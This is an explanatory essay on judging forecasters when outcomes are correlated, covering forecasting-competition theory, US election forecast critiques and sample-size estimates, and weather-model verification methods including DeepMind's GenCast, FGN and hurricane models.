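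The b² comes from the need to rule out luck. With m independent questions, luck moves a forecaster's total score by an amount proportional to √m. The proof handles correlation by bundling each question with the others in its block. There are still m bundles, but each can be up to b times as large, so the allowance for luck grows to b√m. A real difference in accuracy adds up to εm, so m has to grow in proportion to b²/ε² for the difference to exceed that allowance.

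This may be more than necessary. If the questions come in m/b independent groups of b, and every question in a group has the same answer, luck moves the total by an amount proportional to √(bm). The number of questions needed then grows with b, as the design effect would suggest. The earlier preprint, *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023), uses a similar example to show that its allowance for luck is too large by at most a factor of √b. It leaves open whether a better proof could remove that factor.

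The preprint and the 2025 conference paper have the same main theorem and constants. The preprint proves approximate honesty for a wider family of lotteries. The conference paper concentrates on multiplicative weights, adds an example about sequences of events, and corrects the preprint's account of an important case, the random-bias example.

In that example, every question has the same probability of yes, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, so the correct forecast in advance is 1/2. The preprint states that a forecaster who says 1/2 will always look worse than both a rival who says 1/4 and a rival who says 3/4. The conference paper corrects this to say that the forecaster will always look worse than one of the two, since the other has guessed wrong.

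The preprint also describes the example as having block correlation with b = 1 and c = 1/4, which is true but could suggest that the theorem applies. The conference paper instead stresses that c can't be below 1/4 unless b is close to the total number of questions. The theorem needs c to be ε/20, which is at most 0.05 because accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

A forecaster who says 3/4 might also have had good evidence about the hidden probability. Frongillo and colleagues assume that the true probabilities already reflect everything anyone could know, so they count this forecaster as wrong. In a real tournament with one election, the organiser can't tell a gambler from someone who knew more.

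### What the theorem requires in practice

The theorem doesn't apply to our election example. The answers to the other questions reveal who won, which moves the probability of a yes on each question from 50% to about 90% or 10%. Larger blocks don't help, because even if a block contains all the questions but one, a yes on the remaining question raises the probability of a yes on each question in the block from 50% to 82%. The block would have to contain every question, so b would equal m, and the theorem would require m to be greater than 400m², which is impossible.

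Frongillo and colleagues suggest that US House elections fit their definition, with each state as a block and the national swing as the weak influence between blocks. But for ε = 0.1, knowing the results in every other state would have to change each race's probability by less than half a percentage point, and a national swing can change the probability in a close race by far more. California alone has 52 House seats, so the block size b would be 52. With 100 forecasters and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem would then require about a billion races, while the House has 435.

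The requirements are severe even without a national swing. For 100 forecasters and a 5% chance of failure, they are:

| Accuracy gap, ε | Questions if b = 1 | Questions if b = 10 | Largest influence from outside the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 390,000 | 39 million | 0.5 points |
| 0.05 | 1.5 million | 155 million | 0.25 points |
| 0.01 | 39 million | 3.9 billion | 0.05 points |

The two best models in Bosse and colleagues' test of 1,499 questions scored 0.015 apart. Even if all the questions were independent, the theorem would require 17 million of them to guarantee that the winner was within 0.015 of the best.

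These numbers are enough for the guarantee, but smaller ones could work. If the true probabilities were all 50%, an ordinary test would need only about 160 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 between two forecasters. The theorem also requires more extra questions than weak correlation warrants. If each outcome in a sequence matches the previous one 60% of the time, each block must contain seven questions to meet the condition on c for a gap of 0.05, which multiplies the required number of questions by 49. But the correlation increases the variance of an average outcome by a factor of only 1.5.

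The theorem also requires all forecasters to believe that the questions have block correlation with the same b and c. Frongillo and colleagues say it is unclear what happens if one badly misinformed forecaster thinks all the events are perfectly correlated. In a tournament before an election, even well-informed forecasters may believe that most of the questions depend on one result.

Frongillo and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps honest forecasting exactly optimal under any correlation. The organiser could treat all the questions as one event, ask for a joint forecast and hold a single ELF lottery. They consider this far from practical, partly because of the number of possible combinations of outcomes. ELF also needs a score with a fixed range, which rules out the joint log score. The joint Brier score has a fixed range, but with a hundred questions it is nearly the same for every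 sensible forecast, so everyone would have almost the same chance of winning.

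## What fifty state results say about an election forecaster

A US presidential forecast combines 56 contests: one in each state, one in the District of Columbia, and five in the congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska. The winner of each contest gets its electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win the presidency. A forecaster can have the right probability for every contest and still have a badly wrong probability for the presidency, because a candidate's chance of reaching 270 also depends on how the contests are correlated.

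### From state leads to a national forecast

Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in each of ten equal states, and the polling error in each state follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate has a 77% chance of winning any one state. The average lead across the ten states is also 3 points, but its standard deviation is 4 × √[(1 + 9r)/10], where r is the correlation between the errors in any two states.

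| Correlation between state errors | Standard deviation of the average lead | Chance that the average lead holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 points | 99% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 points | 91% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 84% |
| 0.75 | 3.5 points | 80% |
| 1 | 4.0 points | 77% |

Independent errors mostly cancel out, but if the errors are strongly correlated, leading in ten states is hardly safer than leading in one. Counting states won, with a coin toss to settle a five–five tie, gives a similar answer. The candidate's chance of winning is 97% with independent errors and 80% with a correlation of 0.75. The same correlation raises the chance of winning all ten states from 8% to 49%.

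The effect is about as large in real forecasts. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025), in *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, estimated the correlations for 2024 from polls, economic data and prices on the betting exchange Polymarket. On October 25, their model gave Donald Trump an 84.2% chance of winning. When they set the correlations to zero and kept each state's probability the same, his chance rose to 96.8%.

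In the ten-state example, a forecaster can reach 98% only by assuming a correlation below 0.04. In 2016, HuffPost gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning the presidential election because she won 9.8 million of its 10 million simulations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016), the Princeton Election Consortium gave her over 99%, and Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight gave her about 70%. Trump won after the polls missed in the same direction in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

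Natalie Jackson, who built the HuffPost model, later explained the failure in an article for the Center for Politics. Jackson had resisted adding sources of error that seemed subjective, and the model's uncertainty shrank as election day approached, which raised Clinton's chance from 84% in early October to 98%. Jackson doesn't mention correlation between states, but some of the errors Jackson calls hard to measure, such as misjudging who will vote, probably affect polls in many states at once. A model that leaves them out will usually understate both the size of the errors and the correlation between them.

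### Gelman's critique of FiveThirtyEight

A forecaster who sets the correlations between states too low can still avoid an overconfident national forecast by exaggerating the uncertainty in each state. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on *The Economist*'s rival forecast, suspected that FiveThirtyEight had done this in 2020.

In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) pointed to two odd predictions by FiveThirtyEight. Its 95% interval for Joe Biden's share of the two-party vote in Florida ran from 42% to 60%, which is very wide for a swing state. It also gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the election if he won California, although he would almost certainly win California only in a Republican landslide. In the ten-state example, a forecaster who assumed independent errors would need a standard deviation of 11 points in each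 state to lower the chance of winning nationally to 80%. The chance of winning each state would then be 61% instead of 77%.

That October, a reader found a file of 40,000 simulated maps on FiveThirtyEight's site, which let Gelman check the correlations directly. The table shows some of his results from *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (Gelman, 2020).

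| States | Correlation between Trump's vote shares | Trump's chance in the second state if he wins the first | If he loses the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 0.81 | 61% | 6% |
| New Jersey, Pennsylvania | 0.43 | 39% | 13% |
| New Jersey, Alaska | 0.03 | 58% | 80% |
| Washington, Mississippi | −0.42 | 31% | 90% |

Gelman argues that the uncertainty in forecasts for Washington and Mississippi comes from the chance that the polls are wrong or that opinion shifts late in the campaign. Either would tend to move both states in the same direction, even though their voters are very different.

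Silver replied that the correlations came from "microdata" and that the criticisms were "more debatable than wrong". A commenter on Gelman's post offered a better defence: an upset that large is more likely to come from something peculiar to the state than from a national swing. That could explain why a Trump win in Washington would be weak evidence about Mississippi, but not why his chance there should fall from 90% to 31%.

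*The Economist*'s model at one point gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which its builders thought was too high. They fixed some bugs and raised the correlations between states, but the figure only fell to 98%. When they applied the model to the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections, nearly 10% of state results fell outside the 95% intervals, compared with the expected 5%, according to *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*.

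### How long it takes to beat a coin

These critiques tested the forecasts' assumptions, whereas Grimmer and colleagues ask how long it would take to judge forecasters on results alone. They start with a forecaster who has a fixed probability of picking each winner and a pundit who flips a coin. They assume that elections are independent and that the pundit knows nothing about the forecast. They then calculate how many elections it takes for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

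| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, or 75%. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy is ahead of the pundit 37.5% of the time, behind 12.5% of the time and tied the other 50%.

Part of the wait comes from luck in the pundit's coin flips. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 95% chance of calling more than half of nine elections correctly, so comparing the record with 50% takes fewer elections than comparing it with an actual series of flips. But Grimmer and colleagues shorten the wait by counting a lead of a single election as success. It would take about 55 elections to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead over the pundit.

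Suppose the same election happens repeatedly and the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden in 2020. A forecaster who says 89% needs seven elections to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who says 50%. To have the same chance of beating one who says 85%, the forecaster needs 647 elections, which would take 2,588 years. But the 85% forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.0016 worse, so readers lose little by not knowing which of the two to trust.

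### Fourteen elections or more than a thousand

To test whether state results can separate forecasters in fewer elections, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's simulated 2020 maps as the truth and drew one map per election, for up to 1,000 elections. They repeated this 40,000 times. They compared a perfect forecaster, which gave the true probability for each state and the true average electoral vote, with rivals that repeated the actual forecasts of *The Economist*, the betting site PredictIt, a forecast called The Cycle, and FiveThirtyEight's own model from 2016. The table shows how many elections it took to separate each rival from the perfect forecaster at the 95% level.

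| Rival | State Brier score | State winners called | Electoral votes, squared error | Electoral votes, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 | 653 |
| *The Economist* | 21 | 317 | 302 | over 1,000 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 33 | 44 |

The state Brier score works faster mainly because mistakes in different states can't cancel out. If a rival is 10 points too high in one state and 10 points too low in another with the same number of electoral votes, both mistakes worsen its Brier score, but its predicted electoral vote is exactly right.

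Mistakes in opposite directions also reduce the noise in the Brier comparison, as they did with the policy questions. The electoral-vote error depends on a single total per election, and a national swing changes that total a lot. The 302 elections needed for *The Economist* on squared error imply that its predicted total was only about a fifth of a standard deviation from the true average.

The perfect forecaster in the simulation always predicts the average, which is the best prediction under squared error. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. If the distribution of electoral votes is lopsided, a rival whose prediction is closer to the median can do better on absolute error however many elections take place. The figure of more than 1,000 elections in the absolute-error column may therefore be partly due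 to the choice of prediction, as well as a shortage of data.

The times in the Brier column are probably too short, because the simulation used the same kind of FiveThirtyEight maps that Gelman had criticised for their low correlations. If the correlations in real elections are higher, we learn less about the forecasters from each one. Grimmer and colleagues also assume that nothing about elections changes over the centuries, which makes all their estimates optimistic.

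The forecasters in the ten-state example who say 99% and 80% nationally differ only in the correlations, so none of the four measures can separate them. If the true correlation is 0.75 and both are right about everything else, the one who knows the correlation would get a better joint log score for the ten vote margins about 95% of the time after a single election.

### Vote margins and other evidence

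In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman agrees that results can't show which of two reasonable forecasts is better, but thinks the comparison with coin flips is overstated. Forecasters predict margins as well as winners, and elections such as 1984 and 1996 were not toss-ups. A forecaster who predicted those landslides showed more skill than someone who guessed only the winner, but both get the same score if we just count correct winners.

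A simple example suggests that we need fewer elections to detect a forecaster's skill if we score predicted margins instead of just winners. Suppose the national lead varies from election to election with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. This forecaster picks the winner 83% of the time and needs about 13 elections to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than a coin-flipper. If we score the squared error of the predicted lead, the forecaster needs six elections to have a 95% chance of beating someone who always predicts a tie.

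Scoring margins helps less when both forecasts are good. If the uncertainty in a candidate's vote share has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between an 89% and an 85% chance of winning corresponds to only about 0.4 points of vote share. Distinguishing the two forecasts would take about 300 elections if we scored vote shares, down from 647.

Grimmer and colleagues replied to Gelman that a pundit who recognised the obvious landslides would be even harder to beat than a coin-flipper. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, suggested such a benchmark, based on how each state voted last time. He also pointed out that a random guesser doesn't know that Wyoming is safely Republican, so a state-by-state comparison with coin flips would be settled almost immediately. Gelman and Grimmer's team largely agree about the comparison that matters to readers, which is between serious forecasts.

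The record on vote shares is also too short to show much about which kind of forecast is better. Grimmer and colleagues compare forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on "fundamentals", such as economic growth and whether a party is seeking another term. The poll-based forecasts did better in 2008 and 2012, but in 2016 and 2020 the average fundamentals forecast missed by 0.3 points and the poll-based ones by 1.2. Over all four elections the two approaches were practically tied, at 1.0 and 0.9 points. The comparison slightly favours fundamentals because it averages at least ten of those forecasts each year, which lets their errors cancel, but scores poll-based forecasts individually.

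Forecasters can also point to their record in other races. FiveThirtyEight published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of predictions for presidential and congressional elections. But the chart counted each race again for every date with a forecast, and Gelman and colleagues note that the predictions cover far fewer events, in only a few election years. Grimmer and colleagues add that a model that does well in congressional races won't necessarily do well in presidential ones. A good record in other races is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't establish who has the better presidential forecast.

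Betting markets provide another test. The economist Rajiv Sethi and colleagues imagine a trader who believes a model's forecasts and bets on them as market prices change, and they use the trader's profit to measure the model's accuracy. Sethi suspects that a trader who believed in coin flips would lose a lot of money. This test uses price changes throughout the campaign as well as the final result. But a trader who sells before election day can profit just by predicting what other traders will think.

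Analysts can also check how a forecast moves during the campaign. Gelman and colleagues explain that a coherent forecast's future changes should be unpredictable, and that its total movement, measured by adding up the squared changes, should on average equal the uncertainty resolved. For a forecast that starts at 60%, the squared changes up to the final result should add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on average. A forecast that moves by 5 points a day for 200 days has a total of 0.5 even before the result, which suggests it is overreacting to news. This checks only coherence, because a forecast can pass by staying at 60% until election day, whether or not 60% was reasonable. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that neither FiveThirtyEight's forecast nor *The Economist*'s fully met this condition in 2020.

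### Testing the 2020 state forecasts

*The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (*Statistics and Public Policy*, 2023) tests FiveThirtyEight's final 2020 forecasts while trying to allow for correlation.

FiveThirtyEight's probabilities implied that underdogs would win about 5.2 of the 56 contests, and they won three. If the contests were independent, underdogs would win three or fewer 24% of the time. According to the study, correlation probably wouldn't change that percentage much. If Trump does better than expected everywhere, upsets become more likely in states where he is behind but less likely in states where he is ahead.

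In the nine states most likely to decide the election, FiveThirtyEight's probabilities implied 1.8 Trump wins on average, and he won two. The study estimated the correlation between each pair of these states from how often they had voted for the same party from 1976 to 2016. This can produce the same kind of mistake that Gelman found in FiveThirtyEight's maps, because two swing states that usually voted differently will get a negative correlation even if the polls tend to be wrong in the same direction in both. The study's conclusion that FiveThirtyEight did an "excellent job" in these states is also generous, because a result near the middle of the distribution fits many different forecasts.

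FiveThirtyEight did worse on the test of vote shares. For each state, the study calculated the percentile of Trump's result in FiveThirtyEight's forecast distribution. If the distributions were right, these percentiles should average about 50, but they averaged 69.5. That would be nearly five standard errors too high if the 51 results were independent.

The study's estimated correlations had roughly doubled the uncertainty in the number of states Trump would win, so the study doubled the standard error to allow for correlation. The result was still 2.4 standard errors too high (p = 0.016), so the study rejected FiveThirtyEight's distributions.

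Doubling the standard error is probably not enough. With 51 results, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.06. The result stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.10, and at 0.5 it would be less than one standard error from the expected 50. Correlations between winners are also lower than correlations between vote shares. In FiveThirtyEight's simulations, Trump's vote shares in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had a correlation of 0.81, but the figures in Gelman's table imply about 0.55 for the winners.

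In 2020, FiveThirtyEight underestimated Trump in 47 of the 51 places, by an average of 1.9 points across all 51. This describes what happened, so it needs no significance test. But it may have been a single national polling error of a size that FiveThirtyEight's model allowed for, so it is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

### The swing-state sweep of 2024

A 50–50 forecast of the winner doesn't imply a close electoral vote. On October 30, 538's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away* (2024) gave Trump a 52% chance of winning, but put the chance that one of the candidates would pass 300 electoral votes at 60%. The article explains that when polls overestimate a candidate in one state, they tend to do so across the board. Trump went on to win all seven swing states, and some commentators called the near-even forecasts a failure because they had taken a toss-up to mean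 a narrow result. Gelman (2025), in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, defends the forecasts as an honest statement of uncertainty.

Silver had published similar results a month earlier. The seven states have 128 possible combinations of winners, and Silver reported in *The 128 paths to the White House* that the most common one came up in 15,273 of 70,000 simulations, or about 22%. According to The New York Sun's *Vice President Harris Poised for Swing State Sweep*, that was a sweep by Kamala Harris, and a Trump sweep came second with 13,912, or about 20%. In Silver's final forecast, a Trump sweep was the most common combination, at 20%.

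If the seven states had been independent toss-ups, a Trump sweep would have had a 1 in 128 chance, or 0.8%. Silver's final forecast gave it about 20%, which is high for one of 128 possible outcomes, though it still made a sweep unlikely. For toss-ups with equal correlations, a 20% chance requires a correlation of about 0.7 between the states' errors. On the joint log score for the seven states, where lower is better, Silver's forecast gets 1.6 and the independent one gets 4.9. This is good evidence against independence, but it doesn't show whether 0.7 was a better estimate than 0.6 or 0.8.

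The sweep is also weak evidence of who had the best probability for the presidency. Silver (2024), in *The state of play in the 7 states*, estimated that the winners of those states would identify the national winner about 99% of the time. In 2024 all seven went the same way, so a forecaster who leaned towards Trump everywhere would look right seven times because of a single lean.

Several evaluations of 2024 election forecasts have this problem. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) concludes that Polymarket predicted the result better than polls did, particularly in swing states. Chernov and colleagues report that their model's probabilities were closer to the outcome than Polymarket's prices, both nationally and in all ten states they studied. But their model's probabilities were more extreme than the market's, which improves the score in every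 state at once when the favourites win.

Sethi and colleagues have also applied their trading test to 2024, comparing Polymarket with the models of FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Silver (described in Gelman, 2025, *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds*). The comparison covers the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races, but all were decided in the same election. The researchers object to averaging daily Brier scores because a forecast that drifts predictably towards the eventual winner gets a better average, even though the drift is a flaw.

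The polls were fairly accurate in 2024 but underestimated Trump again (Morris, 2024, *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*). It was the third presidential election in a row in which they erred in that direction. If errors were equally likely in either direction each time, all three would match one time in four. Hundreds of state polls underestimated him over those years, but they amount to little more than three observations of whether pollsters have a lasting bias.

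The November 2026 midterms had many more contests, with all 435 House seats on the ballot, but most seats are safe and a national swing affects the rest together. Suppose an analyst compares an AI system with a conventional model on 40 close House races, and the score differences have a correlation of 0.2 between any two races. The 40 races then provide about as much information for the comparison as 4.5 independent ones. Midterms still give forecasters an extra test between presidential elections, and an AI system can easily forecast every race. To test how well the system models the links between races, the analyst would need a joint forecast saved before election day.

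## How weather forecasters test correlated forecasts

Weather forecasters get a new map of the whole planet several times a day, while election forecasters get one new presidential result every four years. But the points on one day's map are correlated, much like the states in one election, so meteorologists have had to find ways to avoid counting the same weather many times.

### A million points on one map

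Global weather models now forecast on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, or about a million points for each variable. A storm that arrives six hours late causes errors at thousands of them. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, studied such errors at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, which is a standard measure of large-scale weather. In five-day forecasts, the errors formed smooth patches at least 1,000 km across.

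The area north of 20°N contains about 400,000 points on a quarter-degree grid but fits only about 170 squares 1,000 km wide. If the errors within each square rise and fall together, an analyst who treats the points as independent will report a standard error about 50 times too small.

Forecasts made at different times are correlated too, because weather patterns last for days and some seasons are harder to predict. In Geer's data, the typical error of a five-day forecast ranged from about 20 metres in summer to 65 in winter. The correlation between average errors was 0.76 for forecasts made 12 hours apart and 0.6 for those made 24 hours apart.

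Most of that correlation disappears when two model versions are compared on the same dates. When Geer subtracted one version's error from the other's, the correlations fell to 0.15 and 0.07, because both versions struggled with the same weather. In *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, Jolliffe and Ebert advise weather forecasters to test both systems on the same data and calculate an interval for the difference, which is much the same advice Miller gives AI evaluators.

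### Whole days and whole maps

The simplest way to handle correlation between places is to average the errors over a region, so that each forecast date contributes one score difference. Clusters of test questions can be handled the same way.

Rain forecasters often use the threat score, which is the number of hits divided by the number of hits, misses and false alarms combined. It is calculated from totals over all the days, not by averaging daily scores. In 1999 the meteorologist Thomas Hamill described a resampling test that works for scores like this. The analyst counts each model's hits, misses and false alarms over the whole map for each day, adds up the days, and calculates the difference between the two models' scores. The analyst then tosses a coin for each day to decide whether to swap the models' counts for that day, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this thousands of times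 shows how large a difference could arise by luck if the models were equally good. Each swap covers a whole day's map, so the test preserves the correlations between places.

If neighbouring days are correlated, the analyst can toss one coin for each block of several days. Each block needs to last longer than the correlation, but longer blocks mean fewer blocks. A 90-day season has only 18 five-day blocks.

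Averaging over a region can hide where one model is better. Researchers therefore often test every grid point separately and mark the significant ones on a map. If the models are equally good, about 5% of the points will still look significant at the 5% level, and spatial correlation will group them into patches that look like real differences.

In 1983 Robert Livezey and Wilbur Chen proposed testing the whole map at once by checking whether it has more significant points than luck would produce. If a map has 1,000 independent points, it would be surprising to find more than about 6% of them significant by luck. If the points move together in 20 blocks of 50, at least 10% of the map will look significant by luck about a quarter of the time, and only 20% or more should surprise the analyst. Real maps don't divide into neat blocks, so Livezey and Chen found the threshold by simulation. They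 were studying how weather patterns relate to an index of the Southern Oscillation, the atmospheric side of El Niño. They replaced the index with random numbers many times and recorded how much of the map looked significant each time. For a comparison of two models, Hamill's coin tosses can provide this threshold.

A whole-map test can show that the models differ somewhere, but not where. In 2016 Daniel Wilks recommended controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the marked points that are false alarms. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than

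(its rank ÷ number of points) × chosen rate.

That point and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. With 10,000 points and a rate of 10%, a lone significant point needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less, but if 1,000 points have p-values of 0.01 or less, all of them count. Wilks found that the method still works when the points are correlated, though it becomes stricter than intended. For typical weather maps, he suggested a rate of 10%, which gives about a 5% chance of marking any point as significant when the map has no real differences. The method doesn't correct for correlation in time, so each point's p-value must already account for it.

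### How long a trial must run

ECMWF tests dozens of changes to its forecasting system every year, and many of them alter the scores by less than 0.5%. These changes are worth making because forecasts improve by only 10% to 20% per decade, and small changes probably account for most of that. Their effects are hard to detect because the atmosphere is chaotic, and a trivial difference at the start can change the forecast for a week later.

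Geer measured this effect by running the same system twice, with only a tiny numerical change between the runs. Over 60 forecasts, the two versions could differ by 1% in their five-day errors, although neither was better. A real improvement would therefore have to exceed about 1% to be significant in a trial of that length.

Geer also removed one of seven similar satellite instruments from the system's data. This raised the five-day error by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%, over about 1,900 forecasts covering two and a half years. The standard deviation of a single score difference was 1.76 metres, about ten times the effect. A trial would need about 750 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

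The correlations between forecasts, 0.15 and 0.07, lengthen the trial further. They multiply the variance of the average difference by 1 + 2 × (0.15 + 0.07) = 1.44, so the trial needs about 1,080 forecasts, or a year and a half at two per day. ECMWF's routine trials at the time used at least 360 forecasts, and a trial of 360 would have missed this effect more often than not.

The usual shortcut, which uses only the correlation between neighbouring forecasts, gives a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.44. It assumes that the correlation falls to 0.15², or about 0.02, after 24 hours, but it was actually 0.07. Geer found that such corrections were typically too small.

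The number of tests caused more trouble, because ECMWF looks at several forecast ranges and both hemispheres, and often compares several experiments at once. With three experiments, Geer estimated roughly a 1 in 2 chance of at least one false positive, about the same as with 14 independent tests. To reduce that chance to 5%, each of the 14 tests would have to count a result as significant only if its p-value was 0.0037 or lower. In an earlier case, ECMWF had to repeat a trial of 360 forecasts after finding a compiler bug, and a significant effect at day seven moved from the northern hemisphere to the southern. Geer found that an ordinary t-test was reliable once it was corrected for both the correlation and the number of tests.

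### Rerunning the past

Weather forecasters can detect a half-percent change because they get new cases every day, and cases a day or two apart are nearly independent, at least when comparing forecasts. They can also create more cases by running forecasts for past dates. Geer started a 2013 version of the system from the recorded weather of each date since January 2011, instead of waiting two and a half years for results.

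Election forecasters can also rerun their models, and *The Economist*'s team tried its 2020 model on three earlier elections. But three elections provide only three national polling errors, and the model's builders already know who won. An AI weather model has a similar problem if its training data include the test period. Google DeepMind therefore trained the model described below on data up to 2022 and tested it on 2023.

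Daily scores are less useful for questions about whole seasons. A forecaster predicting whether the coming winter will be unusually wet gets one result a year for each region, and an event such as El Niño affects many regions at once. Even 30 years of reruns provide only about 30 independent winters, so seasonal forecasters are in a position much closer to that of election forecasters.

### Correct local forecasts and the wrong flood risk

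Suppose a river basin has ten equal sections. On a given day, each section gets either 50 mm of rain or none, and the river floods if the average over the basin is at least 35 mm. There is a 25% chance that a large storm will cross the basin. If it does, each section has a 90% chance of rain, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance from local showers. The correct forecast for any one section is a 30% chance of rain.

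A forecaster who gives each section of the basin a 30% chance of rain but treats the sections as independent will put the chance of a flood at 1%. The true chance is 25%, because a single storm usually soaks most of the basin. Scoring the sections separately can't reveal this mistake.

The organiser can find it by scoring the total rainfall over the basin with the CRPS. Weather forecasters usually submit an ensemble, which is a set of simulated complete maps, so the organiser can compute a total from each map. Even the Brier score of the flood forecast would be enough here. A test would need about 105 independent days to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 25%, and forecasters could collect that many within a year or two.

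Links between days can matter as much as links between places. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, point out that a long run of hot days puts extra strain on the body because people have no chance to recover. A heat warning therefore depends on how one day's temperature relates to the next.

### Joint skill from single-location training

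An AI weather model learns from decades of recorded weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that produces ensembles of 15-day global forecasts. The model scored better than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range. It is a diffusion model, which starts each step with random noise and gradually refines it into a weather map. DeepMind trained it to model the joint distribution of the next map's values given the previous two maps.

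In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained DeepMind's next model, FGN, using only scores for single locations. At each training step, the network produces two sample forecasts of the global weather. The training program calculates the CRPS separately for each variable at every location, averages the results and adjusts the network to improve that average. The score doesn't measure whether the forecast for one place is consistent with the forecast for neighbouring places.

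Such training doesn't guarantee a good joint forecast. Alet, Price and colleagues note that a separate model for each location could achieve the best possible CRPS everywhere without any correlation between locations. They think FGN avoids this because, although each forecast step covers about 87 million numbers, all the randomness in a draw comes from just 32, which affect the network's calculations in the same way across the whole globe.

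To see why this helps, suppose a network receives one random number per draw and has to forecast the temperature in two neighbouring towns. To get a good CRPS in both, it needs the right spread of temperatures in each, so both temperatures have to depend on the same random number. This makes them perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively. Either sign gives the same CRPS, but the network applies the same learned rules everywhere, so its forecasts for towns with similar weather will tend to move in the same direction. If the network had a separate random number for each town, it could score equally well with no correlation between them.

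Too little randomness would also cause errors. If the true correlation between the towns is 0.5, reproducing it takes at least two random numbers. FGN may have a mild form of this problem. Some of its humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh, and Alet, Price and colleagues suggest that slightly more than 32 random numbers might remove them.

They compared FGN with GenCast on 2023 weather, using 56 draws from each. Several of the measures depend on how the numbers in a forecast are related:

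| CRPS of | What it tests | FGN's average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Values at single locations | Marginal forecasts only | 6.5% |
| Regional averages | Links between places | 8.7% |
| Regional maximums | Links between places | 7.5% |
| Wind speed near the surface | Links between two wind directions | 4.8% |
| Height difference between two pressure levels | Links between altitudes | 7.8% |

The regions ranged from 120 km to 3,828 km across. FGN did better on regional averages in 99.9% of the combinations tested. Every combination uses the same year of weather, so the thousands of results aren't independent.

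These results show that FGN makes better joint forecasts than GenCast, but not necessarily that it represents the correlations between places better. Shrinking every local error and every spread by 6.5%, with the correlations unchanged, would also improve a model's regional scores by 6.5%. FGN's gains on regional averages are only slightly larger than that. FGN is also larger, with four networks of about 180 million parameters each, compared with GenCast's 57 million in total, although a version with a single smaller network still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

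Referees raised similar doubts when DeepMind submitted a hurricane model based on FGN to *Nature*. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), one warned that an ensemble could be well calibrated at each point and still distort the larger structure of the weather. Another noted that scoring quantities such as wind speed tests the dependence less directly than examining it would. A simple way to examine it would be to shuffle FGN's draws separately at each location, which keeps every local forecast the same but destroys the links between locations. If the regional scores then got worse, the size of the change would show how much FGN's correlations contribute.

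DeepMind also checked the forecasts' power spectra, which show how much of the variation in a map comes from features of each size. A blurred map has too little variation at small scales, even if its local errors are low. FGN's spectra mostly matched those of real weather, with some extra variation at small scales. During development, DeepMind also used the spectra to identify a badly trained network that produced unstable forecasts, and replaced it.

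### Hurricanes and the number of storms

The hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on FGN's training data plus the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. DeepMind published the model in *Nature* on August 6, 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

The supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) lists how many forecasts each comparison uses. The comparison with the main US hurricane models in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific uses 718 one-day forecasts and 216 five-day forecasts. The two seasons it covers had fewer than 70 named storms in those regions. The AI model issues a forecast every six hours, so a ten-day storm produces about 20 five-day forecasts that an analyst can check.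 Eleven such storms could produce all 216.

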